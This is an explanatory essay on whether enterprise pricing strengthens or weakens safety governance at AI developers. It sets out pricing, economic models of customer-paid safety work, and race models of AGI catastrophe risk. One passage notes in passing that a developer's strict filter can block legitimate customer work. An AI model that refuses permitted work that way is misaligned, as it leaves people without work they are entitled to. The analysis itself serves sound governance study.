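# Do commercial pressures from enterprise pricing strengthen or weaken safety governance at AI developers?

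## How AI developers sell to businesses, and what safety governance means

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, sell access to their models to other companies as well as to individuals. A bank may use a model to summarise loan files, and a software firm may build one into its own product. Large customers can spend far more than an individual, check a supplier before they sign, and write conditions into a contract. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 came from customers each worth at least $100,000 a year.

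Some argue that demanding business customers push AI developers to set up formal safety checks and let outsiders inspect them. Others argue that developers competing for the same customers will cut any safety work that slows them down. Judging between these views requires knowing what the customers buy and which kinds of safety come with it.

### What a business pays for

The basic unit of sale is the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A company whose software calls a model directly pays for the tokens it sends and, at a higher rate, for the tokens it gets back. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 cost twice as much, and the small Haiku 5.5 started at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output. In Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session, Opus 5.5 reads 50,000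 tokens for 20 cents and writes 15,000 for 30 cents. Running the session adds 8 cents, which brings the total to 58 cents. Corporate bills get large because companies run a huge number of these sessions.

Developers also charge by the seat, with a monthly fee for each employee. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* lists a standard seat at $20 per month on annual billing or $25 on monthly billing. A premium seat, with five times the usage, costs $100 or $125. Since August 2026, OpenAI has capped new subscriptions to this plan at 200 seats and pointed larger customers to ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* explains that customers buy that plan through the sales team, on billing terms that depend on the agreement.

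Anthropic's plan for large organisations combines the two methods. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and customers pay separately for every token they use. They pay for a year of seats upfront. Customers who buy the plan online cannot drop seats mid-term and must buy usage as prepaid credits, while those who buy through the sales team get monthly invoices for usage. The heaviest users can negotiate volume discounts and custom terms.

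An enterprise contract is an agreement that a business negotiates with the developer's sales team, usually covering committed spending, security terms and support. During the negotiation, the customer can ask for something the standard product lacks. A firm that buys 20 seats online with a credit card gets the same listed features but has no such opportunity, so any influence that customers have on safety probably comes from the large ones.

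Developers reserve some security and privacy features for their more expensive plans. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists logs of each user's activity, control over how long Anthropic keeps data, encryption keys that the customer holds, and a configuration for organisations under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. OpenAI's cheaper business plan, however, also includes a promise not to train its models on customers' data.

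Anthropic charges extra for one of these features. A customer that wants its data processed only inside the United States pays 1.1 times the normal token rate. The tokens in the coding session would cost 55 cents instead of 50, and a company with a $1 million token bill would pay $100,000 more. Anthropic's price list has no separate charge for testing whether a model could help someone attack a power station. The developer has to recover the cost of that testing through its general token prices, so customers can't see the cost or choose whether to pay it.

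### Two kinds of safety

Safety governance means the policies, staff, board powers, tests and audits a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to train, use or release. Ordinary corporate customers ask about many parts of it but have little reason to ask about many others, so it helps to divide it by who gets hurt when it fails.

Product assurance is evidence that a service is secure, private and reliable for the customer who buys it. Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, including harm to people who are not customers. In *Audits, not essays*, Voica describes the difference from the seller's side, as head of corporate affairs at Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video to businesses. He writes that an airline evaluating Synthesia asks for governance controls and proof that somebody has audited them, not for the company's position on AGI (artificial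 general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). Voica has an interest in this account, because Synthesia uses its certificates to attract customers. He also grants that developers of frontier models face different risks and may need different rules.

Consider a leak of customer data. Suppose that a bank puts its loan files into a model and that a leak would cost the bank $20 million in fines, repairs and lost clients. If better controls at the developer cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, they save the bank $200,000 a year on average, and the bank should be willing to pay up to that much for them. (The figures are invented.) In general a customer's willingness to pay for a safeguard is

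*s* × Δ*p* × *L*

where *L* is the total harm, Δ*p* is the reduction in its probability, and *s* is the share of the harm that lands on the customer. For the leak *s* is large. It is large partly because of the law: the people named in the loan files suffer too, and fines and lawsuits turn some of their loss into the bank's.

Kahn reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025) that Anthropic's own investigators had found Chinese hackers using Claude to penetrate critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam. A bank that uses Claude for loan files loses nothing from such an attack, so its *s* is close to zero however large *L* may be. The network operators would have valued a stronger safeguard, but they were not the customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. The 2026 edition of the *International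 AI Safety Report*, a broad review of the research for policymakers, likewise concludes that companies across the industry have less reason to invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties or are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The bank has a stake in preventing cyberattacks because it may be the next target, but paying its own supplier extra would be a poor way to prevent them. Every other bank would get the protection for free, and the hackers could switch to another developer's model.

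Product assurance and frontier safety also overlap in practice, and the first of the two arguments depends on that overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading developers, groups the theft of user data and the theft of the model itself under information security. A well-guarded server protects against both. Kahn similarly observes that the filters that stop users from manipulating Claude keep it both from revealing company secrets and from explaining how to make a bioweapon. A customer who pays for product assurance may therefore also get some frontier safety.

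But some frontier safety work does not overlap with customers' interests in this way. Delaying a release gives waiting customers nothing they can use. They also gain little from audits of models that a developer uses only internally, although Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should include these models because a model can do harm without being sold.

### Two hypotheses

The view that customers strengthen safety governance can be called the safety-pays hypothesis. A business that builds on a model bears costs when the model fails, so it checks the supplier before and during the contract (due diligence) and will pay more for a model it has reason to trust. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) states that the developer takes an interest in safety because it can charge these firms higher access fees. To earn those fees, the developer needs evidence that its model is safe,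 so it hires security and safety staff, runs tests and submits to third-party audits (examinations by an outside body, whoever pays for them). On this view, once the staff and habits are in place, they also restrain the developer when the danger is to people other than its customers.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits might make commercial sense. If customers could rely on one shared assessment, each would spend less on its own checks, and a developer with a good result would stand out when governments and regulated industries choose a supplier. This is a forecast, since most such audits do not exist yet, and several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's customers in finance and health care had pushed it toward Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. That is a judgement about product assurance,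 so it is much better evidence that buyers care about security than that their demand strengthens safety governance.

A developer may also be unable to charge enough to profit from its safety work. Bargaining power is the share of the gains from a deal that one side can secure through the price. If customers hold nearly all of it, the developer pays for the safety work while customers get nearly all the benefit.

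The opposing view, the race hypothesis, starts from how easily customers can leave. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several developers' models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of a technology company calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If a developer holds a model back for another month of testing, or blocks a use that customers want, a rival can take the contract. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same trade-off between testing time and market share. Managers can see the lost sale but not the harm they avoided, so they pressure the safety team. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet its launch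 date.

Poor information makes this worse. A careful developer and a careless one can publish much the same claims about safety, and the careless one has lower costs. If customers cannot tell them apart, they have no reason to pay the careful one more. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn of adverse selection, in which the better supplier loses out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that competition between AI firms is driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risks. The paper proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy and bases its claim partly on press reports about individual companies, so the claim needs checking against the record.

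The two hypotheses can both be right. Customers might pay for product assurance while their competing suppliers neglect frontier safety. Both effects may also be small. Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, especially at writing code. If performance fully explains that success, customers have little influence on safety governance in either direction.

### What would count as evidence

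The hypotheses differ in what they lead one to expect from records that outsiders can sometimes see.

| Where to look | If safety pays | If the race dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and contracts | Customers ask about dangerous capabilities, release decisions and outside audits | Customers ask about price, speed, privacy and uptime, and stop there |
| Choice of supplier | At equal performance, the developer with the better safety record wins or charges more | Customers follow price and performance whatever the safety record |
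| Release dates | Developers delay a model to finish testing and keep their customers | Testing time shrinks when a rival launches |
| Safety policies | Rules tighten as business customers grow in importance | Rules loosen, and developers cite competitors as a reason |
| After an incident | Customers demand changes even when the victims were strangers | Customers react only if their own data or service suffered |

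A match with the table is not enough to show that customer pressure changed a developer's safety governance, because customers are only one of several influences on a developer. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and California's SB 53 now sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. Employees object or resign, journalists expose failures, and investors make demands. If a developer publishes a safety document in the month a law requires it, the law is probably the reason, even if customers welcome the document.

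A governance step counts as evidence of customer pressure only if someone documented a customer's demand for it before the developer took it, and if law, staff or public criticism does not explain it better. The same standard applies when a developer relaxes a rule. A developer that cites "competition" may mean competition for investors or researchers, so the record must connect the change to business customers or to rivals for their contracts.

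Synthesia obtained a certificate for its management of AI risks in 2024. Voica says that customers wanted audited controls and that the certificate made their purchases much quicker. Customer pressure plausibly led to the certificate, but the evidence is weak because the account comes from the seller after the event, and the EU's AI Act, which entered into force the same year, may also have prompted it. The example also concerns only product assurance. Frontier safety policies, the published rules that link a model's capabilities to required safeguards, are harder to attribute to customers. The *International AI Safety Report* lists a first group of these policies from companies that had signed a voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. If a company wrote its policy after signing, the pledge explains the policy better than customer pressure does, unless evidence emerges of an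 earlier customer request.

The test is strict and tends to undercount customer influence, because companies negotiate enterprise contracts in private. A bank may have insisted on a safeguard without leaving any public trace. If a step fails the test, customers may still have contributed to it.

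## Economic models in which business customers pay for safety

Outsiders rarely see a customer pay for safety, but economic theory can show when one would. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* analyses one AI provider that sells the same model to several competing businesses, and works out how much safety work the provider and the businesses each do when they all care only about profit.

Its running example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. A traveller asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of the model, the provider faces neither legal liability nor reputational damage from such accidents, so its customers must pay for any care it takes.

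### How a provider earns money from safety

Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety work to do on its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

Safety work here means collecting examples of good and bad behaviour and training the model on them. Every agency benefits when the provider does this work, but an agency that does it helps only itself.

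The fee depends on how much better off an agency is with the model than without it. Suppose that the model saves an agency $100,000 in staff costs, that accidents cost it $20,000, and that it spends $30,000 on its own safety training. It gains $50,000 before paying any fee. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of that, $25,000, on top of the cost of running the model. Now suppose the provider does some safety work that spares the agency $10,000 of its own training. The agency's gain rises to $60,000 and the provider's share to $30,000. With four agencies the provider collects an extra $20,000, so it will do the work if the work costs less than that. (These figures are invented.)

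The paper also considers a provider that is liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and everyone invests as before. A contract clause that merely shifts accident costs between the two sides should also leave investment unchanged in this model. Adding new liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the reason to invest. Safety improves on balance if training can prevent most accidents.

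### How much each side invests

An agency's chatbot has a safety level of *k + n^ρ*, where *k* is the number of examples the agency collects and *n* is the number the provider collects, including a baseline of 1 for the model's safety before extra training. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to the agency's task. At *ρ* = 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples add as much safety as 10 of the agency's own.

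Each agency aims for a total of

*k*ₘ = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

- *b* is the accident cost that more safety training could remove.
- *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as training data grows.
- *A* is how much profit an agency loses when its costs per booking rise.
- *λ* is what the agency pays for each example.

The agency collects *k*ₘ − *n^ρ* examples itself, or none if the provider has already reached *k*ₘ.

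Competition between customers affects this target in two ways. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes travellers from its rivals, so each agency invests more than would be best for the industry's combined profit. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales to recover the investment from. In the model, adding competitors lowers *k*ₘ.

As long as the agencies still do some safety work of their own, the provider chooses

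*n*ₛ = (*m* × *φ* × *R* × *ρλ* / *λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

- *m* is the number of customers.
- *φ* is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1.
- *λ*ₚ is what the provider pays for each example.
- *R* is the money the provider receives for each dollar of profit that the fee costs a customer. (The paper writes it as *Mq\*/B*, where *M* is the size of the market, *q\** is a firm's sales per consumer, and *B* is the customer's loss of profit per unit of fee.)

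*R* is where the type of fee matters. Under a subscription, an agency pays a flat sum plus the running cost of the tokens it uses. The flat sum does not affect how many bookings it sells, so a dollar lost to the agency is a dollar gained by the provider, and *R* = 1. A fee on each token makes every booking more expensive to handle. The agency cuts back, its rivals expand, and it loses more than a dollar of profit for each dollar the provider receives. In that case

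*R* = (2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)) / (2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)))

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the agencies' products are. This *R* is below 1, so the provider gets less back from its safety work and does less of it.

Anthropic's Enterprise plan charges a seat fee and bills separately for every token. It counts as a subscription in this sense only if the token price just covers running costs. If the token price includes any profit margin, the plan is partly a token fee.

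The formula for *n*ₛ does not contain *b*, the customers' accident costs. As long as customers do some of the safety work, the provider earns its reward by sparing them that work, so how much it does depends on what the work costs them. If fines for bad advice double, the agencies train their chatbots more, and the provider does the same amount as before.

The formula also omits how useful the AI model is. A more capable AI model earns a higher fee, but the provider gets the extra money whether or not it does more safety work. High enterprise prices are therefore weak evidence that customers are paying for safety. The relevant measure is how much the price would fall if the developer did less safety work. A company may spend spare profits on safety because its founders care about it, but the economic model does not include that motive.

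### A worked example

In an example with invented inputs, four firms have *γ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.5. Each firm pays 10 per example and the provider pays 1, so *λ/λ*ₚ = 10. Bargaining power is equal (*φ* = 0.5), and each firm aims for a total of *k*ₘ = 30.

Under subscription fees, *n*ₛ = (4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 10)² = 10² = 100. Under token fees, *R* = (1.5 × 3.5) / (2 × 3) = 0.875, so *n*ₛ = 8.75², or about 77. If customers use price pressure to halve the provider's bargaining power to 0.25, *n*ₛ under subscription fees falls from 100 to 5² = 25. If the firms keep aiming for 30, the level that maximises the combined profit of the provider and the four firms is (4 × 0.5 × 10)² = 400, which does not depend on *φ* or *R*.

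| Case | Provider's examples (*n*) | Worth to each firm (√*n*) | Each firm's own examples | Provider's spending | Four firms' spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, *φ* = 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 800 | 899 |
| Token fee, *φ* = 0.5 | 76.6 | 8.75 | 21.25 | 76 | 850 | 926 |
| Subscription, *φ* = 0.25 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 24 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Highest combined profit | 400 | 20 | 10 | 399 | 400 | 799 |

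Each firm's product reaches a safety level of 30 in every row, so price pressure does not make these products less safe. When customers bargain hard, they get a lower fee but take over some of the provider's safety work. They are less efficient at it and spend 200 more to replace work that cost the provider 75.

The shift could still hurt people outside these contracts. Someone who uses the provider's own chatbot benefits only from the provider's share of the safety work, which falls from 10 to 5.

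The figure of 30 is not ideal either. With *β* = 1, the firms would maximise combined profit at about 21. The best level is about 32 if we also count consumers' gains from cheaper products. Neither figure includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

Price pressure does lower total safety once the provider is doing all the work. Suppose that accidents cost the firms much less, so that they aim for only 4. The provider now exceeds that target by itself, and a different formula applies:

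*n*_b = (*m* × *φ* × *R* × *ρβbA* / *λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 + *ρβ*))

With *β* = 1 and subscription fees, total safety is 5.4 at equal bargaining power. When the provider's power halves, total safety drops to 4.3 and accidents rise by about 26%. Total safety cannot fall below 4, because the firms would then do safety work themselves. A provider is more likely to do all the work when it has many customers, since the same work lets it charge each of them a higher fee. This second case may therefore describe a large AI developer better than the first.

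### Why the provider does too little

In the table, combined profit is highest when the provider collects 400 examples, but the provider stops at 100 because collecting 400 would cost it another 300 and bring in only 200 more in fees, a loss of 100. The four firms would save 400 on their own safety work and pay 200 more in fees, a gain of 200. If together they paid the provider an extra 150 to collect the 400 examples, the provider would gain 50 and the firms would gain 50 between them.

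No such deal happens in the model. Each firm bargains separately, after the provider has finished its safety work. By then the provider cannot take the work back, so the firm pays only the share that the provider has the bargaining power to extract. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests two remedies. A regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work, partly funded by a tax on the participants, or set a minimum for that work and check it with audits. In this example, a minimum of up to 400 would raise combined profit, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Total safety would stay at 30, so the benefits would be lower safety costs for customers and whatever outsiders gain from a better underlying model. Business customers as a group thus have a financial reason to support audits of AI developers, even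 if no single customer would find an audit worth paying for.

### When rules for customers weaken the supplier

Some customers demand safety because the law requires it of them. A bank, for instance, has to satisfy its own regulator. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a stricter duty on the bank can reduce the pressure on its AI supplier.

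The model has one general developer and one specialist firm that adapts the developer's AI. The two agree on how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an even split and no rules, each side adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

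If the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and the split stays even, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the work and keeps a profit of only 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer earns 0.245, more than before, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a weaker rule within that range reduces safety more. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both sides a share, some weak rule lowers safety in this way.

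Rules that bind both the developer and the specialist work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each side's profit rises to 0.25. Both would like to agree to these levels without a regulator, but the specialist would then gain by cutting back at the last moment. An enterprise contract could solve the same problem if it specified a safety level that a court could verify.

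*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the simpler costs, competition and bargaining in the earlier model. The main reason seems to be when the price is set. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the two sides fix the split before the developer does any work, so once a rule guarantees the final safety level, the developer earns nothing by making the specialist's job easier. In the travel agency model, the provider bargains with its customers after doing its work, so it can charge them for the effort it saves them.

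Real contracts can resemble either model. A new customer bargains over an AI system that already exists, while a customer who signs a multi-year contract agrees to terms before the developer trains its next system. Long fixed-price contracts may therefore give a developer less reason to make later systems safer.

### Safety and new competitors

In the economic models described so far, more safety never makes the AI less useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes that firms already aim for the most profitable balance of safety and usefulness, and that extra data only brings them closer to it. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, assume instead that the two goals conflict. They study an established company and a newcomer, where the established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely.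 Each company trains a simple statistical model, using some of its data to teach performance and the rest to teach safety, and users choose whichever model performs better.

The newcomer can win with a limited amount of data even if the established company has an infinite amount, because the stricter standard permanently lowers the established company's performance. When the established company's data is also limited, the amount the newcomer needs depends on how much the established company has. Using an estimate from research on language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues find a range in which the data the newcomer needs grows as the 0.75 power of the established company's data. If the established company collects 16 times as much, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. Beyond that range, more data gives the established company almost no extra protection.

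The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two safety standards converge. Halving the performance edge that the newcomer gets from its looser standard multiplies the data it needs by about 8, or by 15 or more once the edge is small.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that easier entry can lead to "a race to the bottom for safety". In their model, nobody pays for safety, because users care only about performance and no businesses build products on the AI. The result describes the danger to a careful developer whose customers do not value safety, so it does not contradict the travel agency model.

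The newcomer also needs more data when safety and performance are more closely aligned. For a travel chatbot, giving correct advice about cancellations is both safer and more useful. But refusing a dangerous request may lose a developer some sales, because a strict filter can also block legitimate work. A careful developer is thus better protected against newcomers when customers want its safety work for themselves.

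### Testing the assumptions

In the travel agency model, customers know how much safety work the provider has done. If the firms in the worked example could not observe *n*, the fee could not reflect it, and the provider would have no reason to go beyond the baseline of 1. Each firm would have to collect 29 examples instead of 20, and total spending would rise from 899 to 1,160. The provider would save 99 in safety costs but lose 180 in fees, leaving it 81 worse off than if it could prove its work. It would therefore pay up to 81 for a credible audit. The firms would gain 180 from the audit, even after paying the higher fees.

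This extension is not in the paper, but it is the clearest way to explain, under the safety-pays hypothesis, how customer demand could lead a provider to pay for third-party audits. The audit has to measure work that saves the customers money, because the provider would earn no more in fees by paying an auditor to check anything else.

The model also assumes that a customer can make up for work the provider leaves undone. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it cannot protect the provider's servers from theft or test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. If the provider cuts work that only it can do, nobody replaces it, so the result that total safety stays at 30 does not apply to much of safety governance.

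Having only one provider is a simplification, and an appendix to the paper sketches a version with several. Providers are first matched with customers, perhaps at random, as when one sales team succeeds and another fails. A customer can then threaten to switch during negotiations. The threat lowers the fee but does not change how much the provider invests, because one more unit of safety work still raises the fee by the same amount. This version only works if switching has some cost, since providers would otherwise undercut each other until none made a profit.

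This argument assumes that the provider's bargaining power is fixed. If competition also reduces that power, safety investment falls, as it did from 100 to 25 in the example. In a related case in the appendix, a new provider could enter with equally good safety but would have to recover all its costs from a single customer. Under subscription fees, the existing provider's profit is then (*mφ* − 1) times its spending on safety. In the example, that profit is 99 at equal bargaining power and zero when the provider's power halves. If customers bargain hard and competitors can enter easily, a developer could have no profit with which to absorb a mistake.

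Free models that customers can run themselves also lower the fee without changing the provider's investment, according to the appendix. But customers who switch to one lose the benefit of the provider's safety work, and total safety can then fall to the level they choose for themselves.

In the sketch, a provider cannot win a customer by being safer or lose one by releasing a model late. The sketch therefore leaves out the most optimistic version of the safety-pays hypothesis and the main mechanism of the race hypothesis. The paper is also purely theoretical, so its formulas show the direction of an incentive but not its strength in real contracts.

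The most important limit of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is that it covers frequent, fairly small errors that decline steadily with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its formulas still show that when an accident hurts only outsiders and no law makes the customer pay, the provider does no safety work beyond the baseline, whatever its bargaining power and however it charges. In that case *b* is zero, so the firms' target *k*ₘ is zero too.

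Another appendix allows for several kinds of accident, with a separate investment in preventing each kind based on how much it costs the customers. A developer would spend money to prevent bad travel advice and nothing to prevent an attack on strangers, even with the same customers and the same AI model. The economic model leaves out staff and habits that might carry over from product assurance to frontier safety, so it cannot support the part of the safety-pays hypothesis that relies on them.

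## Economic models in which competition reduces safety

A developer that earns nothing by protecting third parties may still delay releasing a risky model, because a disaster could hurt the developer too. How long it can wait depends on its rivals, who can win its customers while it tests the model.

### One launch decision

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell, and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. In this invented example, the delay would cost the developer $500 million in profit, and the tests would cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 3% to 1%. The tests would therefore prevent an expected $1 billion of harm (2% of $50 billion), which is twice the lost profit. But the developer weighs the lost profit only against the harm it would bear itself, so the delay is worthwhile for the developer only if it would bear more than half of the harm.

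A developer can bear the cost of harm directly, through lawsuits and lost sales, or indirectly, because customers will pay higher fees for a model that causes them fewer accidents. Suppose the developer would bear 5% of the harm, its business customers 20% and third parties 75%. The tests then save the developer $50 million and its customers $200 million. With equal bargaining power, the developer recovers half of its customers' saving, or $100 million, through higher fees. Testing therefore gains it $150 million but loses it $500 million, so it launches without testing. Even if customers passed on their entire saving, the developer would gain only $250 million.

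Economists call this a market failure because the developer's choice makes sense for the developer but leaves everyone together worse off. The developer bears an even smaller share of the losses from the diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms that the *International AI Safety Report* singles out. Someone who loses $50 rarely sues. A harm that appears in ten years has little effect on today's managers. If nobody can trace an attack to a particular model, neither courts nor customers can hold its developer responsible.

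Competition gives developers a separate reason to launch early. Suppose that $100 million of the $500 million is the cost of receiving income three months late, and that the other $400 million is profit on contracts that rivals win during the delay. If every developer had to run the same tests, nobody would lose those contracts, and the delay would cost this developer only $100 million. That is less than the $150 million it would gain from testing, so it would now choose to wait. The developer cares about safety equally in both cases, but launches early in the first because its rivals are free to launch without testing.

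### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled the extreme case, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

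Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can then raise its safety level to only about 0.2 before the other team would overtake it, so the probability of disaster is about 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, its score (capability minus safety) would drop to 0.4, and the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. If each team instead values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The follower could still win by cutting its safety below 0.2, but it would do no better than if it let the safer team win.

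The leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead, and more teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. If teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, the average probability of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill, because the gaps in skill are then already small.

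Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. The teams can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut their precautions in response.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* limits this result to highly decisive races, where a small lead almost settles who wins. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone safer on balance, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The enterprise market is probably less decisive than the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, since a company can buy from several developers and switch when a better model appears. Published capability tests may therefore be less dangerous in that market than their result suggests.

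### More firms, more money and a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

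Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that three equal firms race to AGI, that winning is worth $10 billion if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost each firm $10 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. On average, reaching AGI leaves the winner $2 billion worse off. A firm that stays in the race can expect to lose about $4.7 billion, because it has only a one-in-three chance of winning. If it quits and the chance of catastrophe falls to 50%, it can still expect to lose $5 billion, so it stays.

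In the paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra money can pay for safety as well as speed, while above it, extra money makes the outcome more dangerous. Revenue from business customers is one source of such money, so a profitable enterprise market could help or harm safety even if customers never ask about it.

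### A race with numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race comes from rivalry. In the model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a single share of its computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

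More research shortens the takeoff period, but less than proportionally. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.1. Slowing down gives safety research more time to produce knowledge, which lowers the danger at every later stage, but it also exposes the world to each stage for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm from the extra exposure.

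Two forces discourage developers from slowing down. The first is a contest for commercial leadership, in which arriving a year before two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from one in three to 55%. The second is shared hazard, because a catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. A developer that slows down alone reduces the danger only from its own third of the industry but bears the full loss from arriving later. If all three slow down together, each bears that same loss, but the danger falls by three times as much.

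A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

- *N* is the number of developers, here 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures the cost of waiting for profits.
- *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, here 0.075.
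- *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, here one half.

The formula gives 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule would set the same research share for all three developers to maximise their joint profit. No developer could then get ahead, and each month of delay would cut the hazard at all three, so they would accept a month's delay that cut hazard by only 0.25%.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
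|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then picks the value of *κ* that makes three racing developers choose a 50% research share. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race this fast. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on the assumption that safety research keeps adding knowledge that protects later models. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, a common rule would not slow anyone down.

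A common rule also offers much less benefit if racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, because it then lowers the probability only from 25% to 3.8%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra risk comes from the contest. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after developers take full account of the hazard they create closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. The contest matters less when the starting risk is lower. In the 25% scenario, the average falls to 44%. If racing carries a 15% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 35% of the gap, and at about 12% it closes none.

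### More safety work without less speed

Gan also raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. Racing developers respond to the extra protection by speeding up, increasing their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe under racing still falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it is 4.1%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls and outside audits. Each developer would still choose its own speed, so in the model the accord does not slow the race. Its audits could lower risk by increasing safety work or making it more productive. If safety research became 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% with developers' speed unchanged, but they would raise their research share to 61%, so risk would fall only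 to 66%.

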